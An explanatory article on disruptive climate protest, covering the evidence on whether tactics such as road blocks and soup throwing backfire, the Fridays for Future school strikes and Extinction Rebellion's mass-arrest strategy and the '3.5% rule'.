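# Climate activism, disruptive protest and the radical flank effect

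## What disruptive climate protest is and how its effects are judged

Disruptive climate protest is protest over climate change that interrupts other people's activity, such as traffic, work or a sporting event, without violence against people. It became common in Europe and North America after 2018. That year, a Swedish pupil, Greta Thunberg, began the school strike that grew into Fridays for Future, and activists in Britain founded Extinction Rebellion, which set out to get large numbers of its members arrested. Smaller groups later blocked motorways, interrupted snooker and tennis matches, and threw soup at the glass over famous paintings. They believed that decades of lobbying and orderly marching had failed to get governments off coal, oil and gas. Critics, including some who want strong climate policy, reply that annoying the public sets that policy back.

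Much of this protest is also civil disobedience, which is deliberate, public and nonviolent law-breaking for a political aim. Disruption and civil disobedience don't always go together, though. A pupil who skips class to protest disrupts a school but seldom risks arrest, and someone can break the law by openly trespassing in an empty field without disrupting anyone.

### From marches to sabotage

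Roughly in order of how far each departs from lawful protest, the main tactics and the groups best known for them are these:

- Lawful march. Extinction Rebellion's "Big One" brought some 100,000 people to London in April 2023, by the figure in the Climate Emergency Fund's *Case Statement* (2026); the fund is an American charity that pays for disruptive groups.
- School strike. Since August 2018 pupils in Fridays for Future have stayed out of class to demand faster cuts in emissions.
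- Mass arrest. Extinction Rebellion's members blocked roads and bridges in London in April 2019 and let the police arrest them in large numbers.
- Road block. Insulate Britain sat down on the M25, London's orbital motorway, from September 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. Germany's Last Generation, which has since renamed itself New Generation, began gluing its members to roads in early 2022.
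- Blockade of the industry. Just Stop Oil launched on 14 February 2022, according to UKERC's *Just Stop Oil*, to end new fossil fuel licensing in Britain, and blocked oil terminals that April.
- Symbolic vandalism. Just Stop Oil threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022, and the French group Riposte Alimentaire threw it at the *Mona Lisa* in January 2024.
- Sabotage. On 28 April 2022 about 35 Just Stop Oil supporters damaged petrol pumps at two M25 service stations, according to the *Just Stop Oil* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

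Groups move up and down this list. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would give up disruption, but it came back on 2 September 2026, when about 60 people blocked the road outside Parliament, according to Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months*. Property damage cases also reach court long after the event, and prosecutors do not always win. In November 2026 a jury cleared five Extinction Rebellion activists of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters. Extinction Rebellion UK welcomed the verdict in *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in "Victory for common sense"* (2026).

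*New study reveals public's feelings on climate protest tactics and targets* (Dolan, 2024) describes a survey in which Nic Badullovich and colleagues asked 380 Americans to rate the appropriateness of 16 protest tactics and 16 targets. Boycotts, marches and sit-ins rated highest. Throwing soup on artworks rated near the bottom, alongside physical assault and breaking into buildings, even though glass covered the paintings in the best-known cases. Respondents accepted protest aimed at fossil fuel companies and their chief executives, but rejected protest aimed at commuters or at museums that take no fossil fuel money. Rush-hour road blocks therefore affect one of the least accepted targets.

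Reactions like these separate a movement's radical groups from its moderate ones, whose tactics or demands outsiders see as much more legitimate. The labels are relative. Social Change Lab, a London organisation that studies protest, notes that the sociologist Herbert Haines counted Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as radical compared with the older NAACP. In British climate politics, Just Stop Oil is usually the radical example and Friends of the Earth, a long-established campaigning organisation, the moderate one. Extinction Rebellion has become more moderate since it stopped using disruption as its main method.

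The debate draws throughout on two ideas from research on protest. The activist's dilemma is the finding that tactics that attract attention tend to reduce public support for the protesters. The radical flank effect is a radical group's effect on the support or success of moderate groups in the same movement, and it can be positive (helping them) or negative (harming them).

Two protests in April 2023 illustrate the attention half of the dilemma. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's reading of Google search data, one Just Stop Oil supporter who disrupted the World Snooker Championship drew about as much interest as the 100,000 people at the "Big One".

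### Why "does it work?" is several questions

A protest can change what people think about, what they want, whom they like and what governments do, and it can change one of these without changing the others. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Pollsters often measure it by asking what the country's top problems are. Someone who is no more worried about the climate than last year can still rank it higher because it has been in the news.

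Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports a case where different measures gave conflicting results. People in Britain who had just read a real news article about a disruptive protest were more likely than non-readers to name the environment as a top problem, and slightly more likely to support environmental policies. They were also less likely to call themselves environmentalists, and their concern about climate change had not measurably changed. The researchers asked twelve colleagues whether this counted as a success. Six leaned towards saying the gain in policy support mattered more, one leaned towards the loss of environmentalist identity, and five thought it too uncertain to call.

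In the strict sense, a protest backfires when it reduces support for the protesters' demand or cause, not merely when people dislike the protesters. When the polling company YouGov found that 64% of Britons thought road blocking hinders the climate movement, it measured a belief about backfire. People can hold that belief without changing their own support for climate policy.

Experiments disagree about whether disruptive protest reduces support for climate action. Nylund and colleagues, whose work appears in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), gave 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK descriptions of protests that ranged from a rally with placards to a blockade with spray paint. They found that disruptive tactics can alienate people from the activists, but found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action.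 *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that participants who read about extreme tactics also became less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax, with larger drops for more extreme tactics.

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) separate such results by whether a protest might harm its demand or its movement, and whether that harm might occur in public opinion or public policy.

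| | The demand | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Has activism turned the public against the demand? | Has it turned the public against the broader movement? |
| Public policy | Has it harmed policy on the demand? | Has it increased repression? |

Insulate Britain's motorway blocks of autumn 2021 show how far the four answers can differ. The drivers they delayed had no power over home insulation. As the University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain* explains, the activists hoped to reach the wider public through the media.

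Three weeks into the group's protests, YouGov found that 72% of Britons opposed its actions, up 13 points from the start, while support had fallen from 25% to 18%. Yet the Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism*, which summarises a Yale review of the research, reports that mentions of home insulation in the media and in Parliament rose significantly after the protests. This shows that insulation got more attention, but it doesn't show whether more people came to want the government to pay for it.

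The Eco Experts' *Half of Brits disagree with the protest tactics of Insulate Britain* reports that Insulate Britain declared in February 2022 that it had failed. That November, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced £6 billion for insulating homes, which the group had demanded. Energy prices had soared in between, giving the government a reason to fund insulation regardless of the protests. The Commons Library cites one estimate of a 10% chance that the protests brought the policy forward by about a year.

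Policy towards the movement hardened almost at once. By 23 September 2021, when YouGov (2021) asked the public about it, a court had already ruled that people who went on blocking the M25 could face jail. The sit-down protest lost its organisers goodwill and put them at risk of jail, but it also drew attention to their cause. It may or may not have hastened the changes they asked for.

Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against net zero policies, which aim to add no more greenhouse gas to the air than is removed from it. They find the group's effects on the wider movement and on repression ambiguous. Any conclusion about policy holds only as of a given date. In early 2026, they wrote that the Labour government was keeping its ban on new North Sea licences. By September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had raised the possibility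 of further extraction, and in October the government approved the Jackdaw gas field, as ICN's *Christian activists protest in Whitehall against climate vandalism* reports.

### Three kinds of evidence

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, such as reports of a protest, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the texts. The method's weakness is that reading one text in a survey is unlike living through a campaign, when people encounter a protest repeatedly over days or weeks on television, in newspapers and on their phones. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* raises this objection and adds that asking how disruptive a protest was may itself make the answers more negative.

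Vandeweerdt's study answers part of this objection by using real news coverage instead of invented protests. The researchers collected two years of mainstream British coverage, up to October 2025, and drew 100 articles at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They then compared 2,573 people who had read one of these articles with 649 who had read none. The effects were weak, but each reader saw only one article, with no video or social media. The researchers cannot say whether such small effects add up over hundreds of articles or fade before people read the next one.

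Researchers use before-and-after surveys to study real campaigns. Social Change Lab knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would disrupt the M25 from 7 to 11 November 2022 by climbing the gantries over the road. It had YouGov question 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again from 14 November. Because the second survey followed the same people, a shift in opinion could not come from sampling a different group. But other events between the surveys could also change opinion. Support for climate policies rose between the two surveys, and COP27, the United Nations climate conference held from 6 to 18 November, may have contributed to the rise.

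The researchers credited that rise to the conference because people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most showed no larger increase in policy support than others, and if anything a slightly smaller one. People whose awareness had grown did, however, warm more to Friends of the Earth, which the researchers interpreted as a radical flank effect. Comparing people in this way gives better evidence than comparing two dates, but weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to notice the protest. Someone who followed the news more closely that fortnight might have learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth for that reason.

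It is harder to attribute changes in opinion to protest over longer periods. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* reports that the share of the UK public who want net zero before the government's target date of 2050 fell from 54% in 2021 to 29% in a later survey. Simply comparing those years would mean blaming the fall on whichever group had been protesting at the time, without ruling out other causes.

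A natural experiment uses chance variation to separate cause from coincidence. Rain is the classic example because it keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so a rainy town and a dry one differ by luck in how many people march. Researchers have studied the first Earth Day, in April 1970, in this way. Grist reports that parts of the United States with weaker turnout had more air pollution 20 years later than those with stronger turnout.

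This method requires that the chance event affect the outcome only through the protest, which no data can fully prove. Suitable events are also scarce, and the weather mostly changes the size of large, lawful gatherings. Rain may halve a march but has much less effect on two people on a gantry, so the method works best for the least controversial tactics.

### The interests of researchers and funders

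Many of the people who study disruptive protest, or pay for it, want it to succeed. *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025), the Yale review of 50 studies, finds strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and media coverage in a pro-climate direction, but only suggestive evidence on emissions and environmental policy. Its first author, Laura Thomas-Walters, is an activist with Extinction Rebellion UK. Two of the three people who developed the two-by-two framework, Davis and Finnerty, declare that they have belonged to civil disobedience climate groups, though not Just Stop Oil. Badullovich described his team to Dolan as "scholars and supporters of strong climate action".

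None of this makes the findings wrong, and there are safeguards. Social Change Lab registered its analysis plan before it had the results and published its data. It also reported a trend unwelcome to campaigners. Among people with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies. The Yale reviewers acknowledge that most of their 50 studies measure intermediate outcomes, such as opinion, and that the research focuses heavily on the United States and Western Europe.

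The Climate Emergency Fund has the most direct stake. It gave seed money to Just Stop Oil, and since early 2022 it has funded only groups that use or directly support disruption. It made grants to 136 organisations between 2022 and 2025, including $4.1 million in 2025. The fund argues in its publications that the money is well spent, reporting a median of 135 media stories for disruptive grantees and 8 for the rest. These figures compare grantees before and after the 2022 rule, so they partly reflect different groups in different years.

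The fund's review of the research is more useful, but its scepticism is one-sided. The fund urges "heightened scrutiny" of experiments, especially those that find protest backfires, but calls the evidence from real protests clear. It cites the rise in support for Friends of the Earth around the M25 protest, from 50.4% to 53.7%, as proof of a radical flank effect. It does not mention COP27, although Social Change Lab's own researchers had written that the conference could account for the overall increase.

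## School strikes: Fridays for Future

School strikes disrupt outsiders less than other disruptive tactics do, because strikers mostly interrupt their own schooling. They have also drawn far bigger crowds than road blocks or soup throwing. In *Seeking attention, provoking reactance*, an essay hostile to later climate groups, Bitschnau (2024) recalls that the strikers even came to seem like a "collective conscience". If that is right, they escaped the activist's dilemma for a while, winning attention without losing much goodwill.

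### How the tactic works

Any pupil can join a school strike, because it takes no money, training or membership. Strikers miss a lesson and may be reprimanded. Striking every Friday keeps up pressure between big marches and gives reporters a fixed date. Most countries make school attendance compulsory, so a strike also breaks a rule, which makes it more newsworthy than a Saturday rally by teenagers.

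Striking from school was a mild breach of the rules. Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues surveyed strikers in 13 European cities in March 2019 for *Protest for a future*. Among school students who had been personally invited to the march, 16.8% had been invited by a teacher, slightly more than had been invited by a parent.

Pupils mostly recruited each other. About 72% of the school students had asked someone else to come, usually a friend or schoolmate, and fewer than 3% marched alone, compared with about 20% of adults. Wahlström and colleagues attribute this partly to social pressure, because it is hard to stay behind when friends are going and ask you to join them. That is plausible, but the survey covered only people who turned up, so it can't show how many others were invited and stayed in class.

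### From one striker to millions

Thunberg, then 15, sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018. She went on strike every school day until the general election on 9 September, then switched to Fridays. Pupils in Gothenburg, Malmö and other cities followed, and on 2 November people in 19 places around Sweden joined in. The weekly gathering in Stockholm never drew more than a couple of hundred people before March 2019.

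The first global strike, on 15 March 2019, was much larger than earlier strikes. Wahlström and colleagues put the worldwide turnout at more than 1.6 million. Three more global strikes followed that year, the largest from 20 to 27 September. Organisers timed it for a United Nations climate summit in New York and, in many places, called on adults to join. *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues, presents a second survey, covering 19 cities that week, and cites a reported total of 7.6 million people at more than 6,000 events in 185 countries.

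Such totals are rough. The usual figures for the two main days, 4 million on 20 September and 2 million on 27 September, add up to only 6 million and count anyone who marched on both Fridays twice. Some numbers come from the movement itself, including the 25,000 participants its website listed for Sweden in March. The survey teams' estimates for single cities are a better guide because the researchers were there, though even they could only place the September crowd in Berlin between 100,000 and 270,000. In the seven cities they surveyed both times, turnout grew everywhere except Brussels.

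| City | 15 March 2019 | 20–27 September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 15,000–25,000 | 100,000–270,000 |
| Brussels | 30,000–35,000 | 15,000 |
| Florence | 10,000–30,000 | 50,000 |
| Malmö | 600–650 | 1,500 |
| Stockholm | 3,000–5,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Vienna | 15,000–25,000 | 30,000 |
| Warsaw | 6,700 | 12,000 |

### Organisation and demands

Fridays for Future is a network of local groups that share dates, slogans and a name, though not every country uses the name. Many organisers insist it has no leaders, even while they use Thunberg's posts to build their own followings. The Stockholm strike of March 2019 shows how loosely strikes could be organised. Organisers had planned a standing rally beside parliament, but a few days before, some school classes announced they would walk there together from a nearby square. More classes said they would join, and in the end everyone marched.

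In 2019 the strikers demanded that governments listen to climate scientists and keep to the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Strikers left the policies to experts and politicians, which let people who favoured quite different remedies march together. In the March survey, 59% of school students thought that stopping climate change must come mainly from individuals changing their lifestyles, even though the demonstrations were aimed at governments. There was more agreement about science, with 79% of respondents saying that governments must act on what climate scientists say even if most people object.

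*UN climate report spells disaster* (shriljh1919, 2026), an article in the movement's newsletter, told readers that two United Nations reports from September 2026 had found the 1.5°C goal to be out of reach. It urged them to fight for "every fraction of a degree".

### Who marched, and why

In both surveys, team members counted off rows of the march and picked people at fixed intervals, so that interviewers could not choose whoever looked friendly. Each person picked got a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire, which 1,905 people answered in March and 3,154 in September. In most cities, between a tenth and a third of those who took a flyer responded.

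The marchers were young, but many were past school age. In March, people aged 14 to 19 made up 45% of respondents and the median age was 21, with city medians ranging from 16 in Amsterdam to 40 in Brussels. By September, the teenagers' share had fallen to 31% and the median age had risen to 28. Both surveys probably undercount young people, because the researchers left out most younger children for legal and ethical reasons and teenagers seem to have been less likely to fill in the form afterwards. In Stockholm in March, 76% of the people who answered only a few questions on the spot were under 20, compared with 54% of those who replied online.

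Girls and women made up 58% of marchers in March and 59% in September, compared with an average of 47% at earlier demonstrations that researchers had surveyed in the same way. Wahlström and colleagues suggest that the movement's mostly female leaders drew in young women, but they call this speculation. Among the school students, 71% had at least one parent with a degree, but *Rich kids of Europe*, an analysis of survey data from the 2019 strikes, describes the marchers' social background as mixed.

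About 38% of the school students had never demonstrated before, ranging from 23% in Brussels to 51% in Bremen. The average in earlier European protests was around 10%. Age explains part of the gap, since a 15-year-old has had few chances to demonstrate.

In March, 91% of respondents said they took part to put pressure on politicians, and only about one in ten thought they could rely on governments to solve environmental problems. School students were more likely than adults to say they were defending their own interests (74% against 60%) and less likely to mention solidarity (77% against 92%). In September, most marchers said climate change made them feel worried, frustrated and angry, but only about a third felt hopeless. People without hope seldom go on marches, so this is weak evidence of how young people in general feel.

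### How much was due to Thunberg

Journalists and academics write of a "Greta effect", and the simplest evidence for it is strikers' own accounts. In March 2019, 45% of school students surveyed agreed "quite" or "very much" that Thunberg had influenced their decision to join. In September, de Moor and colleagues found her influence strongest in the three Swedish cities, where more than half of both younger and older marchers gave one of those two answers. Elsewhere, adults were less likely to credit her, and many wrote that they had worried about the climate for years.

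However, people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Someone already keen to protest might follow Thunberg online and later name her as the reason. Brussels had the largest crowd of the 13 cities surveyed in March, yet marchers there were less likely to mention her influence, because the Belgian campaign, Youth for Climate, had its own well-known leaders. Her example may still have prompted the Belgian strikes, but the Brussels turnout suggests that local leaders could draw large crowds without her once the idea of striking had spread.

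*The "Greta Effect" on Social Media* (2024) reviews 63 studies of how people reacted to Greta Thunberg online. According to the review, Swedish news media covered her first strike, and social media then spread the idea. Social media platforms helped her mobilise supporters, but opponents also used them to attack her, often over her age, sex or autism. The reviewers judged the studies too varied to pool into a single estimate, and much of the research covers only Twitter, whose users are not representative of the public.

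The reviewers also plot news coverage, Google searches and public concern about climate change over time. Coverage and searches jumped around events such as Thunberg's first strike, but concern did not. It had been rising since about 2016, two years before that strike. However, the concern figures come from just 13 surveys spread over many years, too few to reveal a rise that lasted a month. The causes of the jumps in attention are also hard to identify. The September 2019 strikes were timed to coincide with a UN summit, so a peak that week could be due to Thunberg, the marchers or the summit.

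*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) comes closer to measuring an effect because it uses a natural experiment. It compared Germans interviewed just before and just after protests and found concern 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards, but this is an effect of the protests rather than of Thunberg herself. The evidence on Thunberg supports only the narrower claim that she brought the issue a great deal of attention and that many strikers believed she had moved them. By early 2024, the reviewers thought her effect had faded as she appeared less in the media.

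### Why the strikes shrank

The pandemic undermined school strikes because pupils could not walk out of closed schools and lost the classrooms where they had recruited each other. Bitschnau argues that lockdowns destroyed the movement's momentum, made mass protest impossible and turned attention to a more pressing danger. *Protesting for the Future in Pandemic Contexts*, a study of Vienna and Berlin, points out that the strikes did not stop altogether. The movement counted 3,615 events in 154 countries on 25 September 2020, well down on the year before but not a collapse. Covid rules capped attendance at many of them.

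Between March and September 2019, the share of marchers who felt hopeful that policy could deal with climate change fell in most of the cities surveyed twice. This drop is a better early warning sign of the decline than the falling share of teenagers over the same months. Organisers had just invited adults, and total turnout had grown so much in places like Stockholm that the number of teenagers there probably rose.

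The movement also weakened as the strikers of 2019 left school. Jakob Blasel, one of the first German organisers, left in 2019 and went into Green party politics, and Thunberg finished school in June 2023. A school movement has to replace its members every few years, and the pandemic interrupted the weekly routine through which older pupils might have passed the habit on to younger ones.

After Covid, the war in Ukraine competed with the strikes for news coverage. The war in Gaza then divided the movement. In October 2023, the movement's international Instagram account accused Israel of genocide, and the German branch publicly distanced itself. The Austrian branch also uses the term. Fridays For Future Austria's web page *Großstreik* (2026), which calls for an October strike, links to a statement on "the genocide in Palestine". It is not known how many people stayed away from strikes because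 of the dispute.

Nobody has properly weighed these causes against each other. Bitschnau's essay, the fullest case for blaming the pandemic, gives no turnout figures and appeared in the journal of a think tank tied to Europe's centre-right parties. His claim that more radical groups took over the movement's public role is better supported. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* found that German media usually included Fridays for Future's demands when reporting on the movement, but covered Last Generation, one of these more radical groups, mainly as a matter of extremism and crime.

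### The movement in 2026

Fridays for Future still holds national strikes, which are best documented in Germany and Austria. The German branch called one for 13 November 2026, during the UN climate conference in Antalya. Fridays for Future's *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026) blames the summer's heat for 16,000 deaths in Germany and demands that the government pay its "climate debt" by funding climate protection and adaptation, above all for poorer countries. Plarre's *Fridays for Future macht mobil* (2026) reports that in July the Berlin group announced actions ahead of elections, arguing that protection from the climate must not depend on social status.

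About 3,000 people joined the climate strike in Hamburg. Böhm's *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (2026) describes turnout in both cities as lower than in the past and the tone as more confrontational. Organisers in Hamburg asked the crowd to use their bodies to spell out a message telling Chancellor Friedrich Merz that he bears responsibility. Hundreds of people took part across the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Teilnehmende bei «Klimastreiks» in Rheinland-Pfalz* (2026).

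Austria's strike on 16 October took place in Vienna and six other state capitals after a summer of record heat. The movement wanted a binding commitment to climate neutrality by 2040 and a stop to large fossil fuel projects. Global 2000, an environmental group, used the day to demand a halt to the rapid building of data centres. News.at's *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026) reports that organisers estimated the Vienna turnout at about 10,000. The survey team had estimated 30,000 at the city's September 2019 march. Organisers have little reason to underestimate turnout, so the actual drop may be larger.

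Most of these events are no longer strikes in the original sense. Of the first 20 towns on the German list, 19 scheduled theirs for 2 pm or later, and several planned lantern processions. The Vienna march left at 2.30 pm. Later hours suit adults with jobs and keep pupils out of trouble with their teachers, but they also remove the minor rule-breaking that helped make the early strikes news.

Young Germans are still protesting. Tens of thousands joined youth protests in more than 30 cities at the end of October 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Zehntausende bei Jugendprotesten*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Meist friedlich, aber Festnahmen* (2026) reports similar numbers three weeks later. These marches were about young people's concerns in general. In Stuttgart, a new youth movement called Gen Z regelt (roughly "Gen Z will sort it out") scheduled its demonstration for the day after the climate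 strike. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Fridays for Future in Stuttgart* ran under a quotation describing the climate strike as "also a Gen Z protest".

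## Mass arrest as a strategy: Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion appeared ten weeks after Thunberg's first strike and asked much more of its supporters. It wanted thousands of adults to block central London and let the police arrest them, because its founders thought this could force a government to negotiate within a week or two.

Extinction Rebellion's founders came from Rising Up, a small network of direct-action campaigners. In late 2019 a spokesperson described Extinction Rebellion's beginnings in New Left Review's *Hot Earth Rebels*. About fifteen people met in a Bristol café in May 2018 and set a target of a hundred public meetings on the climate emergency. On 31 October they declared a rebellion in Parliament Square. Some 1,500 people came, far more than they had expected. In November they blocked five London bridges.

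### How mass arrest was supposed to work

Roger Hallam, a former organic farmer who was studying civil disobedience at King's College London, set out the theory at length. Hallam (2019), in *Common Sense for the 21st Century*, starts from the 60% rise in global emissions since 1990, which he takes as proof that lobbying and gradual reform have failed. He puts the chance that existing politicians will deal with the crisis at "effectively zero", so even a long shot is worth taking. His plan runs roughly as follows:

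1. Thousands of people gather in the capital, where the leaders of government, business and the media are.
2. They openly break the law, for example by blocking roads, and stay nonviolent whatever the police do.
3. They return day after day, since a one-day march rarely costs anyone enough to matter.
4. The government faces a dilemma. If it tolerates the blockades, more people join and its authority drains away. If it cracks down, the public sees people sacrificing themselves for the common good, and more come out in sympathy.
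5. The government negotiates, because it has no other way out.

Hallam wrote that a regime facing one or two weeks of such a revolt was "highly likely" to collapse or make structural changes. He was much less confident that anyone could organise one, and called the odds small or indeterminate.

The plan uses arrests to exceed what the police and courts can handle, and to show that activists are sincere enough to accept a criminal record. The spokesperson told New Left Review that the authorities could not arrest two million people, and that even a few thousand arrests had overwhelmed the police and the courts. According to EBSCO, an American reference publisher, Hallam described mass arrest as essential to radical politics because it demonstrates commitment.

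Most people are afraid of arrest. Hallam's model for overcoming this fear was a rent strike he had organised in London. Tenants were angry about their rents but would not strike alone, so canvassers asked whether they would strike if enough others did. By his account, the fear of eviction then disappeared. He also told protesters to treat their opponents with respect, partly because a government can back down more easily if they have not insulted it.

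An essay on the website Resilience reports an objection to the plan's assumption that arrest affects everyone about equally. The objection is that black people and other ethnic minorities, who have more to fear from the police, would be marginalised in a movement built around getting arrested. In a city as diverse as London that is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because the plan needs enormous numbers of people.

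### The 3.5% rule

The founders took their idea of how many people they needed from two American political scientists, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth then noticed that every campaign in the data that mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had won. As the Commons Library explains, this figure counts people at a single peak event, usually a mass demonstration, not everyone who took part over the years. A crowd that size can cause serious problems for those in power. It is also a sign that many more people who stayed at home sympathise, and it may persuade members of the elite to change sides.

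Extinction Rebellion presented this pattern as something like a law. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) collects examples. The group's American branch said on its website that governments facing 3.5% of the population "inevitably concede or collapse". Speaker's notes for the group's standard public talk put the requirement at only 1–3%.

Matthews, himself a member of Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand, objects that the data cover a different kind of struggle, in which campaigns set out to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or break away from a state. None of the nonviolent cases comes from the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, and none was a campaign to get a law through a democratic parliament. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019), published by the BBC that May, gave examples of the same type. Crowds drove out Ferdinand Marcos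 in the Philippines in 1986 and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia in 2003.

The difference matters because the theory relies on repression backfiring on the government. Matthews argues that autocrats have few tools besides force, and that using it on a mass movement can destroy their fragile hold on power. An elected government can also grant part of a demand, offer the movement's leaders a role, steer them into a consultation, or wait.

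Hallam might reply that he did want something close to regime change. In his booklet, a citizens' assembly chosen by lot takes over sovereignty from Parliament, which keeps only an advisory role. That makes the comparison with Marcos a little less strange, but evidence from democracies is still missing.

New Zealand came close to providing a test of the 3.5% threshold. An estimated 170,000 people, 3.5% of the population, joined the climate strike there on 27 September 2019, and Greenpeace's local branch said this was "enough to change our world". The country passed a climate law that November, but the bill had been before parliament since May.

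Chenoweth (2024) has since weakened the rule, calling it a tendency in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* and reporting that Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. No one knows whether the figure is still informative once organisers deliberately aim for it. Rupert Read, an Extinction Rebellion spokesperson, made a similar point to a local group in Sheffield in December 2019. He said that the movements that passed the threshold had been trying to win over their country, and had reached those numbers as a result.

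Matthews suggests that such a shaky rule spread so widely because movements find it hard to measure success and use press coverage as a substitute. He cites a study of American students who built replica South African shanty towns in the 1980s to make their colleges sell investments linked to apartheid. The tactic got plenty of attention and spread from campus to campus, but colleges with shanty towns sold these investments more slowly than colleges without them.

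### London in 2019

The big test began on 15 April 2019, when protesters occupied Oxford Circus, Marble Arch, Parliament Square, Piccadilly Circus and Waterloo Bridge. They held most of these sites for ten days. The spokesperson, who helped to take Waterloo Bridge, said it became a sort of festival. Many of those who came had seen it on television and had never protested before. Police made more than 1,000 arrests.

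Nobody knows how many people took part. Organisers spoke of tens of thousands, whereas 3.5% of the British population would have been about 2.3 million. The London protests were therefore too small to test the 3.5% rule, but they did test Hallam's claim that a week or two of mass law-breaking leaves a government no choice but to negotiate. The government withstood them without negotiating.

A second rebellion in October was larger, with roughly 1,800 arrests, but this time the police were ready and kept protesters off the bridges, largely confining them to Trafalgar Square. On 17 October a few activists climbed onto the roof of a train at Canning Town station in east London during the morning rush hour, and angry passengers dragged them off.

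Canning Town was a poor choice of target because the train was electric public transport and the commuters on it were disproportionately poor or from ethnic minorities. In a poll the night before, more than 70% of Extinction Rebellion members who responded opposed the action. But the group let anyone who accepted its principles act in its name without permission, and the coordinators, busy in Trafalgar Square, had no quick way to stop it. They had kept the group's name off a plan to fly drones near Heathrow Airport because they had time for long discussions. This openness allowed hundreds of local groups to form quickly, but it also made the whole movement answerable for the actions of a few members.

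### Which demands were met

Extinction Rebellion made three demands of the government: tell the truth by declaring a climate and ecological emergency, cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025 and halt biodiversity loss, and create a citizens' assembly and follow its decisions.

On 1 May 2019, about a week after the blockades ended, the House of Commons passed a motion from the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, declaring an emergency. The motion was not binding, and the spokesperson conceded that the first demand had not exactly been met. Extinction Rebellion UK's *About*, however, states that the 2019 protests led to Parliament's declaration and that thousands of local authorities followed. The timing makes some influence plausible, but school strikes had also filled the news that spring. Matthews attributes the local declarations to a separate grassroots campaign, which he lists among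 the alternatives to mass disruption.

The second demand failed. In June 2019 Britain adopted a legal target of net zero by 2050, 25 years later than the protesters wanted. Ministers had asked their official advisers in October 2018 about a tougher target, before Extinction Rebellion's first action, so the protests can hardly have started that process. They may, however, have made the law easier to pass.

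The demand for a citizens' assembly came closest to success, although the spokesperson had thought it the most radical of the three. Select committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK, which met from January 2020 and had about 110 members, recruited through letters to 30,000 households. But it could only advise, and its task was to discuss how to reach the 2050 target that Extinction Rebellion rejected. Matthews describes this sort of partial concession, in which a democracy adopts the form of a demand but leaves out the part that would have required it to give up power.

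### What the April protests did to public opinion

The best evidence on the April blockades comes from Kenward and Brick's *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (2024). They combined a survey that followed the same people over time with an experiment on news coverage, so each could offset some of the other's weaknesses.

For the survey, a polling company questioned 832 people around the start of the protests, 540 of them again during the blockades and 442 about a month later. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 48% and then 50%. Average concern about the environment rose only a little, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) from the first survey to the last. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. Dissatisfaction with the government's climate policy did not measurably change.

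Average support for the disruption did not measurably change either, but people became more divided in their opinions of it and in their willingness to take part in activism. Kenward and Brick think this happened mainly because people who were already sympathetic became more so. Those who learned of Extinction Rebellion between the first two surveys became slightly more supportive of the disruption, while support among those who still had not heard of it did not change.

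The experiment began within hours of the first blockades, so that most participants would have seen little or no coverage. The researchers randomly assigned 1,441 people to one of four items: a BBC clip about the occupation of Waterloo Bridge, a video in which an activist explained why they had joined, a *Daily Mail* article, or an unrelated BBC clip about Shakespeare's house in London. The table shows how each of the first three changed people's answers compared with the Shakespeare clip.

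| Opinion | BBC clip | Activist video | *Daily Mail* article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about the environment | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dissatisfaction with government action | No effect | Small rise | No effect |
| Support for the disruption | Small rise | Medium to large rise | No effect |
| Willingness to take part in activism | No effect | Very small rise | Very small fall |
| Support for a citizens' assembly | No effect | No effect | Small fall |
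| Belief that people can solve big problems together | No effect | No effect | No effect |

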